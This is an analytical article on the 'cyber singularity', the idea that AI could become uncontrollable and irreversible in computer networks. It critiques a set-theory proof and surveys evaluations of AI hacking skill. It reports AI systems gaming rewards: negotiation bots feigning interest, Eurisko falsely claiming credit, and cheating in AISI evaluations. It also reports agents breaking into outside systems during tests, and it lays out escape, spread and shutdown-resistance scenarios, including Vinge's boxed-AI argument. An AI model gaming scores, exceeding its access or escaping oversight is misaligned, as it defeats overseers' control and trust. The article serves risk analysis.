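# The cyber singularity: the argument that advanced AI could become uncontrollable in cyberspace

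## What "cyber singularity" means

A cyber singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), surpasses human intelligence and, working through computer networks, becomes "uncontrollable and irreversible". This definition follows the legal scholar Tabrez Ebrahim's 2022 chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Cyber Peace*, which discusses how AI could affect conflict between states online.

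For that to come true, someone would have to build an AI system that outdoes people at intellectual work in general, including breaking into computers and keeping intruders out. The system would have to act across networks, on machines that its makers do not run. It would have to keep operating after its operators told it to stop. Anyone who then tried to remove it would have to fail, or succeed only by switching off so much equipment that hospitals and banks could not work.

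"Uncontrollable" and "irreversible" mean different things. A program can run out of control for an afternoon and do no lasting harm once somebody unplugs it. A clerk who deletes the only copy of a land register has done something irreversible without any loss of control. Ebrahim does not specify whether the AI's presence in the networks would be irreversible, or the harm it had done there. The two words are often paired. TechTarget's *What is the singularity?* uses nearly the same pair for the older idea of a technological singularity, but applies it to the growth of technology, which becomes "out of control and irreversible".

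### The older idea behind the name

The technological singularity is the hypothesis that machines smarter than people would bring change that people could not predict or control. The word "singularity" comes from physics, where it refers to the centre of a black hole, and known physical laws no longer apply there. The mathematician John von Neumann applied it to technology in the 1950s, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself.

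The modern form of the idea comes from Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the essay at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He argued that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that forecasting would fail at that point. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge read von Neumann as still having ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself considered the superhuman mind essential, because progress speeds up when something smarter than people drives it, and can lead to still smarter minds.

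Vinge saw four ways the singularity could come about. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The network route is the closest precursor to the cyber singularity, and Vinge wrote that the worldwide internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". It differs in that Vinge's superhuman entity includes the network's users, whereas in a cyber singularity people lose control of the network.

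Vinge wrote that it would be surprising if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The essay also contains an early argument that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. Vinge compared it to a person confined to a house with limited access to the outside, whose masters think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, the masters get about half a minute's worth of thought for each year of the prisoner's time. Vinge argued that over some years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Building strict rules into the machine would not help either, in Vinge's view, because a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would be less able than one without them, and competition would favour the dangerous kind. The house analogy assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters act on its advice, and Vinge does not defend either assumption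 at any length.

Vinge also described how the singularity might not happen. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers supposed, or if engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex hardware, computers would become very powerful but then stop improving, and nothing would "wake up". People would probably remember the period as a golden age.

People disagree about whether the singularity has already begun. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Experts quoted in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed because AI could not yet learn as it went along or make itself smarter. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), published a week later, took a middle position, saying that the leading models had begun to automate research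 but people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Much of the disagreement is over whether AI itself, rather than people, must drive AI development before Vinge's term applies.

### AGI, cyberspace and the vocabulary of attack

AGI has no single agreed definition. A common one is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people. Ebrahim takes the general consensus to be that AGI means machines more intelligent than humans, which many writers would call superintelligence. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes the field's aim as a machine that can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He argues that this is not the same as human-level AI, because humans are not general intelligences. Under the common definition, a further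 step remains between AGI and a cyber singularity, because AGI need not be more intelligent than people, as Ebrahim's definition requires.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines cyberspace to include the internet, telecommunication networks, computer systems, and the small processors and controllers inside critical equipment. Ebrahim divides it into three layers, with hardware such as chips, storage devices and optical fibres at the bottom, the software that tells the hardware what to do in the middle, and the data that machines hold and create at the top. An AI model involves all three. It consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, which someone can store and copy like any other data. It works through software and needs hardware, usually a great deal of it, that somebody owns and powers.

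Intruders mostly get in through the software layer. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the owner never meant to allow, such as a login page that accepts a blank password. An exploit is a way of using the flaw, in this case submitting a blank password. A patch is an update that fixes the flaw, so that the page rejects blank passwords. AI is now used at each stage. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security specialists Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron describe an August 2025 contest in which seven teams' AI systems found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #84* (2026) that by October 2026 governments and companies were hurrying to fix severe flaws that AI had found.

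A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. The classic example, the Morris worm of 1988, had virtually no intelligence. Worms can still do enormous damage. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* estimates that two outbreaks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $10 billion in harm within six weeks. A botnet is a set of hijacked machines under common control. The University of Delaware warned in 2018 that even a home video recorder's computing power can be used in an attack without its owner's knowledge.

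An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, to reach a goal. Schneier, Adkins and Evron describe a 2025 crime in which someone used Anthropic's model Claude to explore networks, break into them, collect passwords and other credentials, and decide which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. The agent served that person's goals. It could plan, which a worm cannot, but nothing in their account suggests that it copied itself as a worm does. The cyber singularity is partly the worry that one system will both plan and copy itself.

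### One name, several claims

Ishaani Priyadarshini and Chase Cotton (2020) introduced the term in *Intelligence in cyberspace*, with a simpler meaning than Ebrahim's. They used it for a technological singularity that happens in cyberspace. Priyadarshini (2021) takes up the same argument in a dissertation, *Exploring the Differences Between Human and Machine Intelligence*. It starts from Vinge's later list of five routes to the singularity and finds that four of them run through computer networks, which makes networks a natural place to look for the event. Priyadarshini then offers a proof from set theory that a singularity is possible there. The dissertation does not settle how the cyber singularity relates to the technological singularity. Some passages equate the two, placing the event in cyberspace, but another describes the cyber singularity as an earlier stage that "will ultimately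 lead to" the technological singularity.

This definition requires only that machines in cyberspace reach or pass human intelligence, not that people lose control of them. The danger comes afterwards, chiefly from bots, automated programs that pose as people and so gain access to sensitive data. Ebrahim cites Priyadarshini and Cotton but emphasizes the loss of control, because the chapter is about an arms race between states and how cooperation might slow it.

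Ebrahim does not define the term quite consistently. Besides the definition already quoted, the chapter has a looser one, in which a cyber singularity is just AGI applied to cybersecurity. An AGI that found and repaired flaws in its owner's network and followed orders would meet the looser definition, even though nobody had lost control of anything. The stricter definition is the one worth arguing about. Ebrahim, who brought the concept into the debate on cyber conflict, still calls the potential for AGI "speculative" and the idea of cyber singularity "fuzzy", because nobody knows which technologies it would require.

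A third use has little in common with these. *AI Cyber Singularity in Light of Astrophysics*, a 2025 post on a Springer Nature community site, compares cyberspace to a collapsing star. The post argues that people produce data at a manageable rate, while AI produces it without limit and data centres, cables and satellites have finite capacity. At some point, it says, the data will overwhelm them and networks will stop behaving predictably, much as physical laws fail inside a black hole. Abdelkarim's *Artificial Intelligence Singularity and Gravitational Singularity* makes the comparison with black holes at article length.

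This is a claim about capacity. It would apply equally to a simple program that filled every disk with random digits, so it requires neither superior intelligence nor an AI that resists its operators. Ordinary measures would address the problem, such as limiting the flow of data, deleting the surplus and buying more storage. The claim also leaves out a limit on how much data AI can produce, since AI runs on the same finite machines that its output is supposed to overwhelm. Overloaded networks may be a real engineering problem, but they don't affect whether people could lose control of an AI, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on them.

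Other writers describe much the same fear under different names. Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2022), in *Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence*, argue that continued use of AI in defence and security could eventually bring about a technological singularity. The path they describe, from AI that guards networks to AI beyond human control, is close to Ebrahim's. They treat this outcome as more or less inevitable, based on what they call existing speculation models, and look for ways to reduce the risk. The Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (September 2026) reported that researchers increasingly found it plausible that AI could break away and pursue its own agenda.

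Two other phrases sound similar but describe threats from people using AI. When Schneier, Adkins and Evron write of a possible "singularity event for cyber attackers", they mean that attacks could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to handle them, with criminals and governments still choosing the targets. The "hackpocalypse" that Hiscott and Hendrycks discuss is a wave of hackers who use AI to wreak havoc, perhaps taking down large parts of the internet. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) rightly distinguishes experts' worry that people will turn powerful AI into a weapon from their worry that people will lose control of it. The cyber singularity falls under the second worry, but the first can contribute to it, because someone who builds an AI to attack networks has done part of the work that a runaway system would otherwise have to do itself.

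### The argument in six premises

Ebrahim's one-sentence definition packs together several claims that could be true or false separately. Spelled out, the argument has six premises.

1. Skill: AI becomes better than people at breaking into software and at defending it.
2. Speed: attacks by AI run faster than people can notice, understand and answer them.
3. Spread: an AI can copy itself to machines outside its operators' control and keep running there.
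4. Self-improvement: AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which speeds up the research again, until its abilities climb at a runaway pace.
5. Loss of control: the AI acts against its operators' wishes, and they cannot correct or stop it.
6. Irreversibility: nobody can afterwards bring the networks back under human control, or not at a cost that society could bear.

The first four premises concern what AI can do. An AI could satisfy all of them and still obey every instruction. Its owner would then have a formidable weapon, but there would be no cyber singularity. The fifth premise therefore needs support beyond evidence of greater ability. The sixth depends heavily on the world outside the AI, including how many machines people could manage without and whether they had kept clean copies of what ran on them.

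Not every version of the worry depends on all six. Ebrahim's is the strong version, which depends on AGI and a self-improvement loop. A weak version requires only a capable AI that nobody can remove from the networks, even if it isn't exceptionally intelligent and never becomes so.

| Premise | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Skill | Yes, as part of AGI | In part: enough to get into machines and stay there |
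| 2. Speed | Yes | Yes, at least enough to keep ahead of the clean-up |
| 3. Spread | Yes | Yes, and most of the weight rests here |
| 4. Self-improvement | Yes | No |
| 5. Loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Irreversibility | Yes | Yes: the AI stays in the networks for good |

The weak version is less dramatic than the strong one and harder to dismiss. The strong version can't be more probable, because the weak one would be true whenever the strong one was. If, for illustration, each of the six premises has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the probability that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Without the self-improvement premise, and with the other figures unchanged, the probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Lowering the required level of skill would widen the difference.

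Real probabilities would be less simple, because the premises are not independent. An AI that improved itself quickly would soon have more skill and speed, and an AI that had spread to thousands of machines would be harder to stop. Someone who expects no runaway in AI research for decades has a reason to reject only the strong version of the argument, while someone confident that engineers could always clean the networks with acceptable losses has a reason to reject both versions.

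## The original argument and its set-theory proof

Priyadarshini and Cotton, who coined the term "cyber singularity," argued from set theory rather than from the six premises. Most earlier writing on the singularity extended past trends into the future, which was a real weakness, and they thought set theory could do better. Their article reappears as the second chapter of Priyadarshini's dissertation.

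They start with the routes by which a singularity might arrive. They then define intelligence, give examples of it in cyberspace, prove that cyberspace belongs to the "realm" of the singularity, and rank machines by intelligence. None of these steps addresses loss of control, which their definition of the singularity does not require.

### Four of Vinge's five routes

Priyadarshini credits the five routes to Vinge's essay of 1993, but Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, lists only four. The five come from a 2008 essay by Vinge in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces the list:

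- Artificial intelligence: people create superhuman AI in computers.
- Intelligence amplification: close links between people and computers raise human intelligence.
- Biomedical: people become more intelligent through direct improvements to the brain.
- Internet: humanity, together with its networks, computers and databases, becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.
- Digital Gaia: the network of small processors embedded in objects becomes effective enough to count as one.

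Priyadarshini reasonably sets aside the biomedical route as the one with no link to cyberspace. But the dissertation changes two of the other routes. In its version of the internet route, people use networks, computers and databases to create "superbeings" that no longer include humanity. Vinge's version does include humanity. In *The Technological Singularity*, a set of notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) even calls this route "Computer Networks plus Humanity" and finds some hope in it that something like humanity could guide further progress. Progress along Vinge's version of the route need not bring machines any closer to surpassing people on their own.

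The other change is that "intelligence amplification" becomes "intelligence explosion" at the start of the proof. I. J. Good used that phrase for the runaway growth in intelligence that an ultraintelligent machine would start. Priyadarshini uses it for large data sets and automation that help people understand data, a definition broad enough to include ordinary tools such as spreadsheets, which would not start runaway growth.

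### Ten properties, any one of which will do

Because intelligence has no agreed definition, Priyadarshini defines it by ten "self-oriented" properties. Self-aware systems monitor their own behaviour and adjust it to meet a goal. Self-improving systems upgrade their own methods. Self-defending systems detect and respond to threats, self-controlling systems steer themselves, and self-destroying systems destroy themselves under certain conditions. The other five types of system replicate, sustain, restore, teach and organize themselves. In a self-organizing system, order arises from interactions between the parts, without anyone directing the whole.

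A system needs to meet only one of the ten criteria to count as intelligent, so the definition is very easy to meet. To see how it fits nature, Priyadarshini lists animals under nearly every heading. Ants appear under self-control, self-destruction and self-organization, while camels and giant pandas qualify for their survival skills. Humans appear in every list, which Priyadarshini takes as confirmation that they are intelligent.

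The argument therefore uses two standards, since humans qualify by having all ten properties while a machine needs only one. To meet the human standard, the next step would have to identify a single system in cyberspace with all ten, but it gives different examples for each property.

Some of the examples are factually correct. The Morris worm did copy itself. A file system called ShieldFS detects ransomware, which is malicious software that locks files for money, and restores the damaged files. An iPhone that erases its data after too many wrong passcodes is classed as self-destroying, and therefore as intelligent, although it only has to count the wrong guesses.

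Priyadarshini misreads the sources for some other examples. As evidence of self-awareness, the dissertation mentions situational awareness in botnets and cites a 2018 conference paper called *Towards situational awareness of botnet activity in the Internet of Things*. That title refers to defenders' awareness of what a botnet is doing. As evidence of self-control, the dissertation cites a review of "digital self-control tools", which are programs that help people stay off distracting websites, so the self-control is the user's. The general example of a self-sustaining system is a device in a 2007 Google Patents entry, which would have to be a perpetual-motion machine to run without external support.

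The dissertation also uses a loose standard in its history of AI. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, predicted that machines would have human-level general intelligence within three to eight years. Priyadarshini considers the prediction fulfilled in 1980 by XCON, a program that the Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out which parts a customer's computer needed. XCON followed if-then rules. If it had general intelligence, then AGI has existed since 1980.

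### The proof

After finding intelligence in cyberspace, Priyadarshini sets out to prove that cyberspace is part of the technological singularity. In the derivation, ⊂ means "lies inside", ∪ means "together with" and the minus sign means "without". T is the set of everything in the "Technological Singularity realm".

1. Vinge's five routes, A, B, C, D and E, all lie inside T. (E is the biomedical route.)
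2. A′, B′, C′ and D′ are the parts of the first four routes that fall in cyberspace. Since A′ ⊂ A and A ⊂ T, A′ ⊂ T, and the same goes for the other three.
3. X is whatever T contains besides the five routes: X = T − (A ∪ B ∪ C ∪ D ∪ E).
4. Y is the rest of cyberspace, the part outside those routes, and Y ⊂ X.
5. Cyberspace as a whole is Z = Y ∪ A′ ∪ B′ ∪ C′ ∪ D′.
6. Anything in Z is in Y or in one of the other four parts, and all of these lie inside T. So Z ⊂ T.

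The conclusion follows from the lines above it, but line 4 is a problem. X is defined as part of T, so stating Y ⊂ X already assumes that the rest of cyberspace is inside T. The only support for this line is the word "clearly" and a diagram that shows cyberspace as a dotted oval inside the area for T. Nothing in the argument rules out an oval that extends beyond T, in which case part of Y would be outside T and line 6 would be false.

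The proof does not need the diagram, because Priyadarshini calls T the universal set, meaning the set of everything under discussion. Every other set under discussion is automatically a subset of T, whether or not it has any bearing on a singularity.

It is also unclear what T contains. If its elements are machines and programs, T is just a large collection of technology, and a router can belong to it without anything happening to the router. If its elements are the events that make up a singularity, a router can't be one of them, so cyberspace does not lie inside T.

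The proof would work equally well with dairy farming in place of cyberspace. Some milking robots use AI to find the udder (A′), software helps farmers understand their data (B′), the farm has an internet connection (C′), and the cows wear collars with small processors (D′). Everything else on the farm, including the grass, the buckets and the cows, is Y. Drawing the oval inside T then places dairy farming inside the technological singularity. The earlier steps also carry over, because cows replicate, heal and learn. By the same reasoning, intelligence exists in dairy farming and a dairy singularity is possible.

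If cyberspace did lie inside T in some meaningful sense, Priyadarshini would be right to infer that a singularity in cyberspace would also be a singularity in the wider technological realm. But that gives no reason to expect a singularity in cyberspace. The converse inference would be more useful, and it fails because a singularity somewhere in technology need not be in cyberspace, just as an earthquake in Portugal need not be in Lisbon. The derivation supports claims about timing even less, since it contains no date, rate or probability, yet the chapter concludes that a cyber singularity is possible "soon", or "may have already happened without our knowledge".

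Priyadarshini chose set theory because "it is easy to prove our claim but hard to disprove it". Being hard to disprove is a defect in a claim about the future. If the cyber singularity could already have happened without anyone noticing, it is hard to think of an observation that would count against the claim.

### Scoring the machines

The final step ranks the ten kinds of system. Priyadarshini uses eight traits, adapted from a list in a 1995 article by W. Rudloff on intelligent machines: memory and knowledge, communication, creativity, common sense, abstraction, problem-solving, pattern recognition and architecture. Each kind of system gets 1 for each trait it has and 0 for each it lacks, and the total is its intelligence score.

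The scores in the chapter's table do not always match the text that explains them. Based on the text, self-improving systems should score 4, for memory, communication, problem-solving and an architecture, but the table adds a point for common sense. Self-restoring systems should score 6 based on the text, but they score 7 in the table, which adds a point for problem-solving.

| Kind of system | Score by the text | Score in the chapter's table | Score by the text, without the three traits all ten share |
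|---|---|---|---|
| Self-organizing | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Self-defending | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Self-aware | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Self-restoring | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Self-controlling | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Self-sustaining | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Self-learning | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Self-improving | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Self-destroying | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-replicating | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Every kind of system gets three of the eight points, for memory, communication and having an architecture. The chapter's conclusion lists self-defending systems among the least intelligent, even though they scored 7 out of 8. "Self-defending" is presumably a mistake for "self-destroying".

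The top score is the strangest. Self-organizing systems get 8 out of 8, and they are the only ones with a point for creativity. Priyadarshini's examples of such systems include fault-tolerant routers, which keep data moving when part of the equipment fails. The two works cited in support are about creativity as a self-organizing process. Even if creative minds organize themselves, not everything that organizes itself is creative. Salt crystals, for example, are not. Self-learning systems, which include the neural networks behind modern AI, score 5. They get no point for pattern recognition, which is one of the things neural networks do best.

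Priyadarshini concludes from the ranking that a cyber singularity might start with a self-organizing system. Self-improvement and self-replication, the two properties that matter most to the wider argument, tie for last with self-destruction, according to the text. Their low rank has no bearing on concerns about runaway AI, because the scores record whether Priyadarshini thought a whole category of systems had a trait, and nobody tested individual systems.

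The chapter also plots its examples of intelligent systems by year and finds an upward trend. But the plot includes only systems the chapter cites, and technical writers cite recent work more than old work, so some upward trend was likely in any case.

### The experiments

The chapter's evidence does not make up for its weak proof. Near the start, Priyadarshini presents six experiments as hints that a singularity is possible, taking them from a 2018 article by Ushir and Kadam on how a singularity would affect human life.

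The most famous story dates from June 2017. In this telling, two Facebook chatbots negotiated successfully in a new language that only they understood, and Facebook "had to shut down the systems" because it could not control them.

Mike Lewis and colleagues, who ran the research, described something more modest in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). They trained programs to haggle over a few books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each side. The programs first learned from several thousand negotiations between people, then practised against another program and earned points for the value of what they won. When both programs kept learning from each other, their messages drifted away from normal English because they earned points only for the deal, not for writing sentences a person could read. The researchers therefore let only one program learn and kept the other fixed. This was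 a routine change to an experiment, and the programs had not escaped the researchers' control.

The same paper also reports that some of the programs learned to feign interest in an item that was worth nothing to them, so that they could concede it later. Nobody had programmed them to do this. The dissertation's list of AI failures includes a similar case from 1982, in which a game-playing program called Eurisko raised its score by falsely naming itself as the creator of valuable items. In both cases, the programs found a dishonest way to score well because their makers had rewarded the score. This is a better reason to worry about control than a private language, though none of these programs was anywhere near human intelligence. Most of the other failures on the list are plain malfunctions, such as an office assistant that rescheduled one meeting fifty times, by five minutes each time.

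The other experiments provide mixed evidence. According to the chapter, IBM's Watson, which beat a champion at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, understands questions "at a deeper level than the human mind", but three chapters later Priyadarshini reports that Watson "did not actually understand anything". Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot that supposedly became a Japanese citizen, actually received a special certificate of residence from a Tokyo ward that wanted to make local government more approachable. The officials' decision does not show what the chatbot could do. The strongest evidence comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose program beat two professionals 5–0 at the strategy game *StarCraft II*. That result is impressive, but it covers only one video game.

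### The argument at its best

The same material supports a better argument. Machine intelligence has to run on computers, and the official definition of cyberspace includes computers as well as networks. So if machines ever surpass people, they will almost certainly do it on equipment that belongs to cyberspace. This argument needs no diagram and seems sound, but it is nearly uninformative because it would apply to almost any intelligent machine, even one that barely used a network.

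A more interesting version of the argument is about how the routes combine. Vinge's 2010 notes leave out the biomedical route, and the four that remain all run through cyberspace. Vinge describes work on them as "concurrent and interacting", and considers the breadth of projects that might lead to a singularity one of the strongest arguments that it will happen. A better AI model, a more convenient interface and a cheaper sensor are each useful alone, but once the internet connects them, the model can learn from the sensor and act through the interface. Progress on any one route would then tend to show up in cyberspace early, and might speed up the others.

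Speed is another reason to watch the networks. In the 2008 essay that Gizmodo quotes, Vinge imagines an experiment that transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". He bases this possibility partly on malicious code that spreads very quickly, such as the Slammer worm.

Unlike the set-theory proof, this version could turn out to be wrong. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to look for machine skill, because a break-in either works or it doesn't. But progress in AI does not always appear there first. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and its skill did not depend on the internet. Early signs may appear wherever a task has clear rules and a score. Even if they appear first in cyberspace, the argument is only a guide to where to look. It includes no estimate of how likely people are to find anything alarming. People would also be part of whatever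 emerged from two of the four routes, intelligence amplification and the internet.

### Telling people from bots

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots posing as people, were already failing when the dissertation appeared. Priyadarshini describes an attack that solved about 71 per cent of Google's puzzles, at 19 seconds each, and suggests that such successes might mean bots are approaching human-level intelligence. But a program that can pick out the right pictures may be unable to do anything else. In later chapters, Priyadarshini looks for tests that bots would still fail.

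They propose twelve kinds of test. Priyadarshini expected bots to have trouble summarizing a paragraph, translating a complicated sentence, or explaining why a father put on his boots to help look for a lost dog. In one trial, Microsoft's CaptionBot mistook a drawing of a blue sun and a purple cloud for a logo. Chatbots now write summaries and translations routinely, and a polished summary that arrives within two seconds is more likely to be from a bot than from a human.

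One of the tests failed in the dissertation's own experiments. A bot was expected to classify "Elly loves burning trees" as positive because of the word "loves". But a neural network that Priyadarshini built to sort positive sentences from negative ones was right 96.4 per cent of the time on one data set and 97.8 per cent on another. The dissertation concludes that sentiment may not be the best way to tell people from machines.

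Priyadarshini placed more hope in memes, the captioned pictures that people adapt and share online. After entering the right password, a user would see a meme and choose its meaning from four options. The system would then delete the meme so that no bot could learn the answer. The dissertation describes this as almost impossible to break, but a bot guessing at random would be right one time in four. If it could retry with a new meme each time, its chance of getting in within ten tries would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. Requiring three correct answers in a row would cut the chance to 1 in 64 per attempt, but would also lock out more people who misunderstood a meme.

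To show that machines could not understand memes, Priyadarshini tested several programs on 750 images, 150 from each of five popular templates. The best text-reading method extracted the whole caption from only 98 images (13 per cent). The programs for recognizing facial expressions failed on two of the four templates that had emotions to detect. These are poor results for reading captions and faces, but none of the programs attempted to interpret a meme's meaning, and no people took the test for comparison, so the experiment could not show much about understanding.

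The dissertation also includes a more theoretical argument that memes are endless and keep changing, so no amount of training could cover them all, and understanding them "may always remain an unsolvable problem" for AI. English sentences are endless too, yet the sentiment network could classify sentences it had never seen. A learning system does not have to see every case in advance if the cases have something in common, and memes do, because people make them from templates. In March 2023, less than two years after the dissertation, OpenAI introduced GPT-4 with examples that included its explanation of a meme in which chicken nuggets form a map of the world.

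The chapters on memes are also hard to reconcile with the chapter on the cyber singularity. If understanding memes is part of human intelligence and machines could not do it in 2021, then machines had not yet matched human intelligence, and the cyber singularity had not "already happened". Priyadarshini suggests that memes could "delay or evade" the technological singularity. A login puzzle based on memes might keep bots out of accounts for a while, but it would not stop people from developing more capable ones.

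## Whether AI surpasses people at breaking and defending software

The skill premise is that AI will become better than people at both breaking into software and defending it. A single score cannot show whether this is true, because the work has several stages that require different skills, and AI has advanced much further in some stages than in others.

### The stages of attack and defence

An attacker starts by finding a flaw, either by reading a program's code or by feeding the program strange inputs until it crashes. The attacker then turns the flaw into an exploit, which is often harder because an exploit has to make the program do what the attacker wants, not just crash. Attackers seldom want only one machine, so they move through the network, perhaps from a receptionist's computer to the server that holds the medical records. Defenders have to patch the flaw, preferably before anyone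 uses it, and notice any intruder who gets in.

Computers can automatically check some of the work of attacking and defending software. They can test whether an exploit runs the attacker's command. In a practice network, testers can hide a string of characters on the last machine and see whether the attacker retrieves it. A flaw that crashes a program is easy to confirm, but a mistake in the program's logic, such as an online shop accepting an order for a negative number of items, is not. Tests can show that a patch stops the original exploit and that the program still does its usual jobs, but a slightly different exploit may still work. Detection is the hardest to score on a real network, because a defender who has seen no intruder can't tell whether there was one.

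Automatic checks matter because developers train models partly by trial and error. A model can attempt thousands of problems while a program rewards the attempts that work, and no expert has to read them. The checks also help when the model is in use, because an agent that can see its exploit fail can try another.

A model can be good at one stage and mediocre at the next. Claude Opus 5 is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not train specifically for cyber work. In its system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had improved at finding vulnerabilities but was still well behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

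### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to the 2026 models

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven machines attacked and defended copies of the same programs without human help. Each had to find flaws, prove that it could exploit them in its rivals' copies, and patch its own copies without breaking them. The organizers wrote the programs for the contest and ran them on a stripped-down operating system, so the machines worked in a simpler setting than ordinary commercial software. A machine called Mayhem won the $2 million first prize. It then competed against teams of people in the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference and finished last.

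The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. According to its April 2026 evaluation, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. The evaluation used two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to exploit a weakness in a single system to retrieve a hidden "flag". In cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, a model has to chain many steps together. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. Another, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.

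A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Test | Human comparison | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level capture-the-flag tasks | Rated as expert work | Mythos Preview, April | 73 per cent success |
| The Last Ones | About 20 hours, by AISI's estimate | Mythos Preview, April | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
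| The Last Ones | The same | Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | The same | GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | No time given | Mythos Preview, April | Never finished |
| Cooling Tower | No time given | Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |

No model could do any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

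The ranges were easier than real networks in several ways. The model started with access to the network, so it did not have to break in. There were no defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The missing penalty seems the most serious omission, because an attacker who can set off alarms freely needs much less skill than one who has to avoid detection. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, and that nobody could say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

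AISI also estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long an expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, close to the pace that the evaluator METR has found for software work in general. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert eight to twelve hours, on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure how much better the model might be.

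These scores may understate or overstate what the models can do. AISI capped the amount of text a model could read and write per task, and without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. But AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some passes may not reflect the skill being tested.

The comparison with human experts is also weaker than it looks. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks, including few of the longest ones, and relied on estimates for the rest. More fundamentally, if experts can finish every task in a test, the test can show that a model matches them or works faster or more cheaply, but not that it can do something they can't.

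### Flaws that nobody had found

OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra goes further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber skill in its safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

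Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on them. Experts also tested it on a browser and an operating system that their makers had hardened against attack. In the browser, Astra chained exploits to break out of the protected area around a web page and run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

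This is better evidence of high skill than a range with no defences, since many capable people look for flaws in browsers. But "hardened" describes the software, not whether a security team was watching the network and could cut the intruder off. OpenAI also gives no human score for any of these tests, so they show that Astra can do difficult expert work, but not how often a good human team would succeed. OpenAI acknowledges that AI agents have also broken into real outside systems during tests, so the danger extends beyond practice networks.

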